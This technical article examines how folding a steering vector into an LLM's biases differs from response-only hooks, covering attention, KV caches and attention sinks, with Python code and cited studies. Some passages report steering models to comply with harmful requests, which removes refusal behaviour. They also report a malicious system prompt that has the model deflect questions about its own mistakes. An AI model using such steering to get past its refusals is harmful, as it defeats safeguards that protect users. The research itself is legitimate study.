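| Value | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Attention with original keys and values | 53% | 20% | 20% | 7% | 1.94 |
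| Attention when all tokens shift | 53% | 20% | 20% | 7% | 2.94 |
| Attention when only response tokens shift | 37% | 13% | 37% | 13% | 2.00 |

In this simplified head, steering the whole sequence leaves the attention unchanged and raises the output by 1. Steering only the response tokens lowers the prompt's share of the attention from 73% to 50%. The shifted values then add 0.5 to the output, but the reduced attention to the first prompt token subtracts nearly as much, so the output barely changes.

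### Why real models depart from it

RMSNorm breaks the assumption that every token receives the same shift. If $r_j$ and $r'_j$ are the root mean squares of token $j$'s stream before and after steering, its normalised copy moves by

$$g\odot\left[\frac{\alpha v}{r'_j} + \left(\frac{1}{r'_j}-\frac{1}{r_j}\right)h_j\right].$$

The first part is the steering vector, which has less effect at tokens with a large residual stream, and the second is a slight rescaling of what the token already contained. Suppose the first prompt token in the example has a residual stream twice as large as the others, so its key and value receive only half the shift. Ignoring the rescaling, its share of the attention drops from 53% to 41%, and the head's output is 2.46 instead of 2.94. The cancellation fails most at the first token of a sequence, whose residual stream can be far larger than any other token's.

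Llama's rotary position encoding makes the extra score depend on the distance between the two tokens. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. What remains of $m_t$ is a sum of terms that rise and fall with distance. The fastest pair rotates by one radian per token, so a contribution of 1 at distance zero becomes 0.54 at one token and −0.99 at three. The slowest pairs hardly rotate over thousands of tokens, so their contributions still cancel almost completely. The effect therefore depends on which pairs the shift $\kappa$ mainly affects. Llama doesn't rotate the values, so their shift still passes through.

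The MLPs also make the shift less uniform from layer to layer, as in the Qwen model that Sinii and colleagues studied.

### What carries the effect

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, derive the part of a head's output that comes directly from the steering vector. In the notation used here, it is

$$\alpha\left(\sum_j \frac{w_{tj}}{r'_j}\right) W_o^{(k)} W_v^{(k)}(g\odot v).$$

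Only the number in brackets depends on the text, so each head adds a varying amount of one constant vector, much as a bias would. For refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, one head's contribution points towards words close in meaning to "forbidden", whichever of three methods produced them.

The researchers then tested which parts of attention matter. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B at every token, including those in the prompt, both to make the models refuse harmless requests and to make them comply with harmful ones. In separate runs, they blocked one route through attention at a time. For instance, to freeze the attention weights, they ran the model without steering at each step, recorded the attention weights and used them in the steered run.

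| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.83% |
| All changes to values | 64.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 47.00% |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17% |

Steering alone made the models comply with 80–85% of harmful requests. Freezing the attention weights lowered this to 70–74%, while freezing the values lowered it to 6–33%. This fits the simplified head, in which the shift acts mainly through the values. The experiment covers one behaviour in three small models, and it doesn't separate the prompt's values from the response's. Still, it suggests that changing the prompt's cached values affects refusal more than changing its cached keys.

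But changes in attention can damage other abilities. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector to the queries alone, at every layer and head. As in the derivation above, shifting the query changes each score by a different amount. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 normally received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from those tokens to less relevant ones, and did so more at higher strengths. On school-level maths problems, the steered model's output sometimes described the price of a pizza as missing when the prompt stated it.

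In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on these problems fell from 75.2% to 22.5%. When Luo and colleagues removed the components of the vector most responsible for drawing attention away from the relevant tokens, accuracy recovered to 66.6%, while the steered model's score for truthful and informative answers hardly changed (65.9 against 66.1). This is good evidence that the lost attention caused most of the drop in accuracy. They had chosen the strength that steered best, so weaker steering would probably reduce accuracy less.

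The damage also grew with context length. In this test, the model was steered to put its answers in quotation marks and asked for a fact hidden in a long text.

| Steering method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Vector added to queries | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Vector added to attention's input | 98.3% | 79.9% | 55.7% |

This may be because the same drop in a token's score can reduce its share of attention more when there are more irrelevant tokens. If the relevant token's score is 10 points above that of each of 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it receives 96% of the attention, and losing one point of that lead reduces its share to 89%. With 16,000 irrelevant tokens, the same loss reduces its share from 58% to 34%.

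The method in the last row of the table is closest to what happens in the layers after a folded edit, because it shifts queries, keys and values together. But it adds a vector in every layer, and the study didn't compare steering the prompt with leaving it unsteered. A response-only hook also shifts the response's queries, so it can cause the same kind of damage. Folding adds the uneven key shifts from RMSNorm and position encoding, and it shifts the prompt tokens' queries, which changes how those tokens attend to one another.

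### Steering all tokens or only the response

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. In their honesty test, the system prompt gives the model a role in which it has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. A malicious version of the prompt tells the model to deflect. A second test uses a system prompt that makes the model dismissive towards people in distress. The researchers added a fixed vector at one layer to counteract the malicious prompt, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

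| Model and trait | Good system prompt, no steering | Malicious prompt, no steering | Malicious prompt, response steered | Malicious prompt, all tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | 93 | 24 | 38 | 75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | 81 | 25 | 62 | 78 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | 94 | 31 | 45 | 80 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | 83 | 20 | 60 | 71 |

Steering all tokens worked better than steering only the response in every case, and the difference was by far the largest for honesty. It slightly lowered coherence in Llama (89 versus 91 for honesty, and 87 versus 93 for compassion) and slightly raised it in Qwen. In each row, both versions use the same layer and strength. A bias on Llama's `down_proj` would reproduce the all-token version, so someone who tested this honesty vector on the response alone and then folded it into the bias would get a much stronger effect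 than expected.

Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. This is plausible but unproven, because they didn't repeat the comparison with a neutral system prompt.

In another comparison, steering the question as well as the response made little difference. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, applying the vectors either to both the question and the response or to the response alone. For each version, they searched for the strength that brought coherence to 80 out of 100 and measured how strongly the answers showed the trait. With constant vectors at a single layer, adding the question changed the trait score by between −1.9 and +7.7 points.

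The studies differ in two ways that could explain this. One is how they chose the strength. Herbster and colleagues also picked the best strength for each version, but only from 1 to 5. For honesty in Qwen the best value was 5, so a stronger response-only vector might have narrowed the gap. But in Llama the best value for honesty was 4, below the limit, and the gap was still 37 points.

The other difference is that Heyman and Vandeputte steered prompts that contained only a question, with no instruction to behave in the opposite way. This seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap. If so, steering the prompt matters most when it contains instructions that conflict with the vector.

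### Steering only a few tokens

The October 2026 paper *One Token Can Be Enough* tests Prefix Steering, a much shorter intervention that starts at the final prompt token and stops after one or a few tokens. The paper compares it with "full" steering on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks are refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a maths problem in each of two formats.

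Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and preserved more accuracy on general knowledge or maths questions. Full steering gave stronger control in some cases. In one example, steering only the final token of a request for drug synthesis instructions made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue refusing without further steering. A brief intervention could also change how the model wrote its final answer after long reasoning, so the effect didn't depend on the opening words alone.

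"Full" steering here covers the final prompt token and every generated token, but no earlier prompt tokens. A folded vector also affects all of those earlier tokens, so its side effects could be larger or smaller than those measured in the paper for full steering.

The paper also gives a rule for trading the number of steered tokens against strength. If the attention weights stay fixed, a vector of strength $\lambda$ at several tokens has the same effect on a head's output as a vector at one of them with strength

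$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\text{attention to all the steered tokens}}{\text{attention to the single token}}.$$

If the steered tokens together receive 40% of the attention and the final prompt token receives 4%, the single-token vector must be ten times as strong to match them. In OLMo 3 7B, this formula gave the closest match on average among the strengths the researchers tried. It also gives a rough estimate of how much folding increases a vector's effect. If a response-only vector acts on tokens that receive 30% of a head's attention, folding it at the same strength makes its effect through the values about 3.3 times as large.

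A proof in the same paper helps explain why changing a few cached tokens can be so effective. In a simplified attention head, shifting the key and value of one existing token by the right vector can produce exactly the same output as adding another token to the prompt. The proof leaves out normalisation and position encoding, and the right vector depends on the text. In OLMo 3 7B, the vectors that came closest to reproducing this effect pointed partly in the same direction as ordinary difference-of-means vectors. A steered prompt can therefore act somewhat like a prompt with an extra instruction. Steering more tokens didn't improve the imitation and tended to increase the error.

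*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* similarly reports that its prompt-only vectors disturb attention less and preserve more of the model's abilities than vectors applied to the whole sequence, and that they require 1/37 of the extra computation. It also argues that whole-sequence vectors can lower text quality at any strength.

This result is compatible with the simplified head. Steering the whole sequence makes the shift of the keys cancel there, but it also shifts the query of every response token, and that shift doesn't cancel. Vectors that act only on the prompt affect those queries only through the cache. The comparison also involves vectors trained for different positions, so it can't be used to predict the effect of extending a response-only vector to the prompt.

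### A prompt's own effect is uneven

A written instruction affects some tokens more than others. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this by running the same answers through a model twice, with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and subtracting the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was strongest at sentence markers and at points where the answer could turn sycophantic or not, and there was almost none at some other tokens. In some layers, the instruction added almost nothing new except at the first few tokens of the question.

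A folded vector has the same strength at every token, including those in the prompt and system message. One experiment compared this constant strength with strengths set separately for each token by a small trained function. With steering at a single layer of Llama-3.2-3B and coherence fixed at 80, the trait score was 91.1 with variable strength and 79.3 with constant strength. With vectors at every layer, the scores were nearly the same, at 98.6 with variable strength and 98.9 with constant strength.

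Later layers seem to supply some of the unevenness that constant steering lacks. At the steered layer, activations steered with a constant vector were less similar to those from a real instruction than unsteered activations were, but in later layers they were more similar. Biases in many layers may therefore imitate an instruction better than a single bias. The all-layer vectors in this experiment covered the question and the response, which is close to what such biases would do, and they beat written instructions in two of the three models at matched coherence.

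### System messages, documents and earlier turns

A folded model processes its system message with the vector already in place. This was useful in the tests by Herbster and colleagues because the system message was malicious. In ordinary use, the operator wants the model to follow the system message. A vector for long, friendly answers might weaken an instruction to reply in one sentence, and folding could weaken it further by changing the cached form of the instruction. A vector that agrees with the system message might reinforce it instead.

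The edit also applies to text that the user quotes. Suppose someone folds a positive-sentiment vector into the biases and asks the model to sort customer reviews into good and bad. The vector is now added at every token of every review. This leaves the differences between the tokens' residual streams unchanged at the edited layer, so the model may still rank the reviews correctly, but its threshold for calling a review good could shift. A response-only hook can also bias the verdict, though it leaves the cached representations of the reviews unchanged.

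In a long conversation, the edit applies to every earlier question and answer. With response-only steering, earlier answers stay steered only if the software keeps the cache between turns. If it discards the cache and processes the conversation again as a new prompt, the hook skips those answers, and the same vector can produce a different reply. A folded model gives the same result either way, apart from rounding.

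Herbster and colleagues also ran conversations of five and ten turns with all-token steering. The fixed vector kept the models honest or compassionate throughout, but it made Llama-3.3-70B repeat itself. In the ten-turn conversations with distressed users, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%, and coherence declined. Two methods that steer only tokens below a threshold produced less repetition. The researchers didn't run these conversations with response-only steering, so the repetition may come from using a constant vector at all rather than from applying it to the prompt. The same uncertainty applies to the drop in MMLU scores, where all-token steering lowered Llama's score from 82.2 by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion.

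### Sharing cached prompts

Many services process a long system message once and reuse its cache for every request. With a response-only hook, the unsteered model and every steering vector can share that cache, because the hook doesn't change the prompt's activations. With folding, each combination of vector and strength needs its own cache.

In the example with a bias in layer 15 of 32, the original and folded models could share the prompt's cache for layers 1 to 15. For a 32,000-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, those layers account for about 1.9 GB of the 4 GB cache. Standard serving software stores and reuses the cache for all layers together, so sharing only some layers would require custom code.

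Using the wrong cache wouldn't cause an error, because the two models' caches have the same shape. If the folded model answers from the original model's cache, only the response is steered. If the original model answers from the folded model's cache, only the prompt is steered, and a supposedly unedited model shows some of the edited behaviour. The risk is greatest in systems that pass caches between machines, for example when one machine handles prefill and another decoding. A comparison between the two models should start with an empty cache for each.

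## What happens at the beginning-of-sequence token and other attention sinks?

Many tokenizers, including Llama's, put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of every text. A response-only hook skips this token, while a folded bias adds the steering vector to it. The BOS token needs separate treatment because later tokens attend to it heavily. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B directs almost 80% of its attention to this token, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025).

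An attention sink is a position that draws much attention whatever its content. The same position usually holds massive activations, which are a few entries of the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an entry of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. Setting four such entries to zero in one layer reduced the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their usual averages changed almost nothing, so in effect they were a bias that the model had learned in training and stored at the first token.

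### How the first token becomes a sink

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output comes only from its own value, while the output at other positions is usually an average over several tokens' values. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether this isolation helps create the sink. They ran Llama-3.2-3B without a BOS token and forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself in every layer. The share of heads that put more than 30% of their attention on that token rose from 0.1% to 74%.

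An early MLP then amplifies the difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the details for Llama 2 7B. Let $x$ be the normalised copy of the first token's stream that this MLP reads. In each entry that becomes massive, the MLP's output is roughly

$$\lambda\,(s\cdot x)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number and $s$ is a direction that all these entries share. Attention in the early layers moves the first token towards $s$. For most other tokens $s\cdot x$ is close to zero, so they develop no massive activations.

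The massive activations stay in the stream until sublayers near the end of the model cancel them. The layers differ between models:

| Model | Number of layers | Layers whose MLPs create the massive activations | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |

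It hardly matters which token comes first. Of all the items in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary, 99.8% produce massive activations in first position.

### Why attending to the sink does almost nothing

RMSNorm brings the first token's residual stream back to an ordinary size before each sublayer. The normalized vector has nearly all its length in a few entries and is almost the same for every token that has massive activations, so the sink's keys are nearly constant too. *SinkRouter* (2026) reports that these keys are shorter than other tokens' keys and form a compact, separate cluster. Their high attention scores must therefore come from their direction, which the queries of other tokens tend to align with.

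The sink's value vectors are also short. The normalised copy has only a few large entries, so the value depends mainly on a few columns of the value matrix, and training can keep those columns small without much effect on other tokens. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, measured this in π0.5, a robot-control model that reads a text and image prompt. In layer 1, the BOS token's value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with 6.19 and 12.50 for other kinds of token. The BOS token's largest stream entry was 1,049 to 3,784 times the median.

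A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even a head with nothing to contribute must attend to something, ideally a token with a small value vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the BOS token, whose value vector is the shortest in their example, so it adds very little to the residual stream.

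### A vector added after the sink has formed

Most steering vectors enter in the middle of a model, well after the massive activations appear. RMSNorm then nearly erases the vector at the first token. For a small vector, and without the learned gain, the earlier formula for the shift of the normalised copy simplifies to

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h+\alpha v)-\text{RMSNorm}(h)\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha v_\perp}{\text{rms}(h)},$$

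where $v_\perp$ is the part of $v$ at right angles to $h$. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, use this approximation to explain why training hardly disturbs the sink.

In LLaMA2-7B, which has a width of 4,096, the first token's two largest entries average about 2,557 and −1,507. These alone give its residual stream a length of 2,968 and a root mean square of 46.4. Suppose an ordinary token's stream has a root mean square of 0.5, and therefore a length of 32, and that $\alpha v$ has a length of 8 and is perpendicular to both streams.

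| | Ordinary token | First token |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 32 | 2,968 |
| Root mean square | 0.5 | 46.4 |
| Length of the normalised copy | 64 | 64 |
| Movement of the copy when $\alpha v$ is added | about 16 | about 0.17 |

The vector moves the first token's copy about 93 times less than an ordinary token's. To move it as far, $\alpha v$ would need a length of over 700, more than twenty times the length of an ordinary token's residual stream.

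The reduction varies between models. In LLaMA2-13B, the massive entries are about half as large and the median entry is about twice as large, so a similar calculation gives a factor of roughly 20. Norms on the sublayers' outputs may lower this factor further. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with such norms, its largest entry was 520, compared with 3,818 in the standard design.

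The steering vector stays in the first token's residual stream. After layer 31 of Llama 2 7B cancels the massive activations, the vector is no longer small relative to the rest of the stream, but only one layer remains to process it.

Including the first token in the hook should make almost no difference for a vector added in the middle layers, because the sink's keys and values stay close to the originals either way.

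### How attention to the sink changes

Folding can still change how much attention the sink receives, because it shifts the keys of all the other tokens. In the simplified head from the previous section, the extra score $m_t$ cancelled because every token received it, but here the sink does not receive it, so it no longer cancels.

The formula for the prompt's share under response-only steering therefore applies again, with the sink in place of the prompt. If $a$ is the sink's share of the attention with the shifted query but the original keys, folding multiplies it by

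$$\frac{1}{a+(1-a)\,e^{m_t}}.$$

The share left for the other tokens matters more for the output, because their values are the ones with substantial length.

| Sink's share with original keys | Others' share with original keys | Others' share when $m_t = 1$ | Others' share when $m_t = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| 98% | 2% | 5.3% | 0.7% |

A nearly inactive head can therefore become more than twice as active, or even less active. The sign of $m_t$ depends on the head and the current token, so one vector can have both effects in the same layer.

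The sink also dilutes the steering vector's effect through the values. If the sink receives 80% of a head's attention and its own value hardly changes, only about 20% of the shift in the other tokens' values reaches the head's output.

*ZeroTuning* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much changing sink attention matters. They multiply the first token's attention weight by $\gamma$ and rescale all the weights to sum to one. This is the formula above with $\gamma = e^{-m_t}$, so $m_t = 1$ corresponds to $\gamma = 0.37$. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the first token's attention helped on a sentiment test, while reducing it helped on two question-answering tests. Changes in the first two thirds of the layers usually had more effect than changes in the last third. When they used labelled examples to choose $\gamma$ and the heads, accuracy improved by a relative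 19.9% on classification tasks and 4.5% on question answering.

In a later comparison, *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains when combining ZeroTuning with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy on four text benchmarks rose only from 56.2% to 56.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, and on four image benchmarks it fell from 77.3% to 74.8% in Qwen3-VL-8B. In folding, unlike in ZeroTuning, nobody chooses $m_t$ to improve accuracy. The effect is probably minor, at least for refusal, because Cheng and colleagues lost little by freezing all attention weights, including those on the sink.

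### A vector added before the sink forms

An early edit could interfere with the process that creates the sink. In Llama 2 7B, early edits include changes to the embedding table, any bias in layer 1, and a bias on `o_proj` in layer 2. A bias on `down_proj` in layer 2 is late because it is added to the residual stream at the same point as the massive activations. In Qwen3 8B, the early stage lasts until the MLP in layer 7.

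The sink can withstand large changes to the first token. Suppose an early vector halves $s\cdot x$ there. The massive activations then shrink to a quarter, so the largest falls from 2,557 to 639, still about 3,000 times the median. RMSNorm removes most of the difference, so later layers would receive almost the same vector as before. The vocabulary test also supports this, since nearly any token can start the process despite the differences between their embeddings. A steering vector that points directly against $s$ could still do serious damage, and the 2024 experiment with zeroed entries shows how severe it could be.

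In some models, the sink depends much more on the BOS token's own embedding. Peng and colleagues counted the heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention, with and without a BOS token before the text.

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% |

In the Llama models, almost all of the loss is in the first two layers. Mistral hardly forms a sink without its BOS token, so adding a vector to every row of its embedding table seems riskier. The sink in GPT-2, an older model that adds a learned vector for each position, barely depends on the BOS embedding. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that zeroing that embedding preserves 99.7% of the attention to the first token, while removing the first position's vector preserves only 3%.

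An early vector might also create new sinks by pushing ordinary tokens towards the direction that triggers massive activations. A strong enough edit can do this. In a Llama-based speech recognition model, *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) rotated an ordinary token's state towards that of the BOS token, and the token became a sink with massive activations. Rotating two existing sinks away from that direction removed both the sinks and their massive activations. These rotations targeted the sink direction, so a steering vector made for an unrelated behaviour is much less likely to have the same effect.

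In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) made smaller changes before the sink appeared, altering how the tokens' states were spread around their average. They then measured attention to the first token in later layers. Changes along their chosen direction weakened the sink in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened it in GPT-OSS, and random changes of the same size had different effects. In Qwen2.5, pushing in this direction or the opposite one made a difference of about 2 percentage points to the next layer's attention to the first token.

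These results show that early states influence the sink, but we can't use them to predict the effect of a folded vector, because Yang and Song changed the differences between the tokens' states while keeping the average of all the states fixed. At the layer where it enters, a constant vector instead shifts the average and leaves the differences unchanged.

A weaker sink doesn't necessarily make the model worse. Zhu and colleagues let the BOS token attend to the whole prompt in a single layer, which made its state depend on the prompt. Attention to it fell by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B, yet average accuracy rose in both models. But they chose the layer for each model and task by testing accuracy on separate questions, so the same change in another layer might reduce accuracy.

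### Checking the first token once

One run of each model, original and folded, on the BOS token alone is enough to check whether an early edit has damaged the BOS sink. The first token attends only to itself, so later text can't affect its residual stream, keys or values. Within each model, these are therefore the same for every prompt that starts with the BOS token.

The code below continues the Llama example from earlier.

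```python
bos = torch.tensor([[tokenizer.bos_token_id]])

def first_token(path):
    model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
        path, dtype=torch.float32)
    with torch.no_grad():
        states = model(bos, output_hidden_states=True).hidden_states
    return torch.stack([h[0, 0] for h in states])

before = first_token(name)
after = first_token("llama-steered")

print(after.norm(dim=-1) / before.norm(dim=-1))
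print(torch.cosine_similarity(before, after, dim=-1))
```

The first line of output gives the ratio of the two streams' lengths at each layer, and the second gives their cosine similarity. For a vector added in the middle of the model, both should stay very close to 1 until the last layers, where the massive activations disappear. After an early edit, a length ratio far below 1 in the middle layers would mean the massive activations have shrunk. The cosine similarity matters more because RMSNorm removes differences in length.

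This check doesn't show whether ordinary tokens have become sinks. That requires running normal text and looking for residual stream vectors with unusually large norms at other positions. If only the first token has changed, one can restore its original cached keys and values, which are the same for every prompt.

### Models without a BOS token, and sinks later in the text

Qwen models don't put a BOS token in front of the text, but they still form a sink at the first position. In Qwen2.5 7B, 98.4% of vocabulary tokens produce massive activations there. In a chat, the first token normally belongs to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the system message, the user's turns and the model's replies, so its state is as constant as a BOS token's. In plain text, the first token varies, so the check above has to be repeated for each first token of interest.

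A model can have several sinks at the start of the sequence. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found them at the first three positions in DeepSeek-14B, which hold the BOS token and two tokens from the chat template. The second and third tokens can attend only to this fixed opening, so their states don't depend on the user's message either. For a model like this, the check should cover the whole opening.

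LLaMA2-7B has a different kind of extra sink, at the first full stop or newline. It develops at the same layer as the first-token sink, so a vector added in the middle layers is again tiny compared with the sink's massive activations. But this sink comes partway through the text and may have attended to earlier words, so one run can't cover every prompt.

Some models also form what Wong and colleagues call secondary sinks, often thousands of tokens into the text. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one reasoning trace looked ordinary until layer 22, where an MLP turned them into sinks. Secondary sinks are usually tokens with little meaning. They draw less attention than the BOS token and last for between 2 and 22 layers. The researchers found them in Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and related models, but not in Llama 3.1.

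A vector folded into layer 15 of such a model is added after the first token has become a sink but before these secondary sinks form, so it could change which tokens become secondary sinks or how strong they are. Tokens that will become sinks already form a separate group by layer 19, so the layers before that affect which tokens they are. The effect of adding a constant shift in those layers is unknown. Folding would reach secondary sinks in long prompts and documents as well as any in the model's own reasoning, whereas a response-only hook would reach only the latter.

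### Do edits at the first token reach the output?

Large edits to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token affect the model's output. In *SinkTrack*, Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) replaced the token's cached value with an average of the prompt's features, and the model produced meaningless text. Scores on several benchmarks improved when they instead blended this average into the token's state. Their final method uses attention to pass information from the prompt to the BOS token at every fifth layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised accuracy on M3CoT, a test of reasoning about images, from 44.1% to 66.9%.

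This gain may come largely from a weak baseline. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on the same benchmark, the model scored 63.0% with step-by-step prompting alone and 62.7% with SinkTrack. On the four text benchmarks, SinkTrack raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 56.2% to 57.3%. The collapse after replacing the value is more informative here because it shows that the sink's value vector can't be arbitrary, even though its norm is small.

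Zheng and colleagues set the BOS token's value vector to zero in their robot-control model, and the share of successful attempts rose by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another. Even a small value vector contributes something when its token receives a large share of the attention, and in this model the contribution was apparently harmful.

SinkTrack differs from folding because it gives the BOS token information about the prompt, which a folded vector doesn't contain. These value experiments replace or zero the sink's value after RMSNorm, so the norm can't shrink the change. A folded vector is added to the residual stream before the norm, so in the middle layers it changes the sink's value only slightly. ZeroTuning is the closest match to a late folded vector because it changes only the attention to the first token and leaves that token's value alone.

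### The missing experiment

No published work seems to compare all-position steering with and without the first token. *One Token Can Be Enough* points out that steering the first token would be the natural counterpart to placing an instruction before the prompt, but its experiments steer only from the last prompt token onward.

A simple comparison would use the same vector, layer and strength in four versions of a model: no steering, steering at every token, steering at every token except the first, and steering at the first token only. Steering at every token matches a folded bias exactly. To steer at every token except the first, the hook must skip the first position during prefill but not during decoding, because each decoding call contains only one new token. Models with several sinks in the chat template would need another version that skips the whole fixed opening.

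For each version, one would measure the target behaviour, the perplexity on ordinary text and the attention to the first token. The KL divergence between the second and third versions' next-token probabilities on the same text would be the most sensitive measure, because it could detect differences too small to change the generated words. Repeating the tests with random vectors of the same length would show whether any difference is specific to the steering vector.

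The choice of layers matters most. One set should come before the MLP that creates the massive activations, and another well after it. If the calculation above is right, the second and third versions will be almost identical for the late layers, and steering only the first token will have almost no effect. The outcome for the early layers is hard to predict. It may differ between Llama, where the first position alone is enough to create a sink, and Mistral, where the BOS embedding is essential.

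## How can a folded edit be brought closer to the edit that was tested?

The simplest fix is to repeat the original test with a hook that adds the vector at every token. Those results apply to the folded model because the hook is equivalent to the bias. Developers who need the response-only behaviour can instead apply the bias only to response tokens, and those willing to train can fit a new bias while applying it at every token.

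### Choosing the strength and layer with every token steered

Some steering software makes the first remedy a small change. In IBM's ITI example, it only requires changing `token_scope` from `"after_prompt"` to `"all"`.

The vector can stay the same, but its strength needs a new search. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, the highest strength for all-position steering was about 1/27 of that for response-only steering. A search could therefore start at the response-only strength and halve it five times, giving six strengths down to 1/32 of the first. Testing these at five candidate layers takes 30 runs. Picking the best of 30 inflates its score, so the final score should come from prompts not used in the search. The search doesn't need a hook, because one can write each candidate vector into the bias of a model already in memory.

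Folding the vector into a later layer brings the edit closer to a hook that steers only the last prompt token and the generated tokens, because fewer layers then compute keys and values from the steered prompt. A vector added at the end of the last layer never changes the KV cache, since no later layer reads it, so folding it there gives the same responses as the hook. A vector added one layer earlier changes only the last layer's cached keys and values.

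A vector placed near the output is weaker. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a time and averaged accuracy over six maths benchmarks. With sampled answers, the model scored 14.3% without a vector, 29.4% with one in the last layer and 40.1% with one in the best middle layer. Vectors in all layers together reached 42.9%. Accuracy doesn't fall smoothly towards the output, because vectors in two late layers scored only about 21%, worse than one in the last layer. The researchers trace this to the norm at the input of a nearby layer.

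The last prompt token is important for such late vectors. The last-layer vector in Qwen mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word, which the model predicts at the last prompt token. A hook that starts with the first generated token would miss most of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector favoured "Step". With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later tokens, since it stays active after the first word.

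### Switching the bias off for the prompt

A model can reproduce response-only steering exactly if its code multiplies the stored vector by a switch $m_t$:

$$h_t + Wz_t + m_t\,\alpha v, \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{for prompt tokens} \\ 1 & \text{for generated tokens.} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary Llama code has no switch for choosing which tokens to steer, so this remedy requires the special inference code that folding was meant to avoid. IBM's software offers four settings, all applied with hooks. They are `"all"`, `"after_prompt"`, `"last_k"`, which steers a chosen number of tokens at the end, and `"from_position"`, which starts steering at a chosen position.

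A program that handles one request at a time can set the bias to zero, process the prompt, and restore the bias before decoding. This doesn't work on a busy server, because engines such as vLLM can process one user's prompt in the same batch as another user's response. These engines need a separate value of $m_t$ for every token in the batch.

### Processing the prompt with the unedited model

Two ordinary checkpoints can give the same result without any change to the layers. The unedited model processes the prompt and fills the cache, and the folded model continues from there. This deliberately mixes the two models' caches, unlike the accidental mixing described earlier as a risk. Apart from rounding, the output is the same as with a response-only hook.

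The code below continues the Llama example. The unedited model processes the first `n` tokens of a prompt, and the folded model processes the rest.

```python
plain = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, dtype=torch.bfloat16)
folded = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "llama-steered", dtype=torch.bfloat16)

def answer(ids, n):
    with torch.no_grad():
        cache = plain(ids[:, :n], use_cache=True).past_key_values
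    return folded.generate(ids, past_key_values=cache,
                           max_new_tokens=200)
```

The value of `n` decides which hook the combination reproduces.

| Tokens that the unedited model processes | Tokens that receive the vector |
|---|---|
| The first token | All others |
| The system message | The user's message and the response |
| The prompt except its last token | The last prompt token and the response |
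| The whole prompt | The generated tokens |

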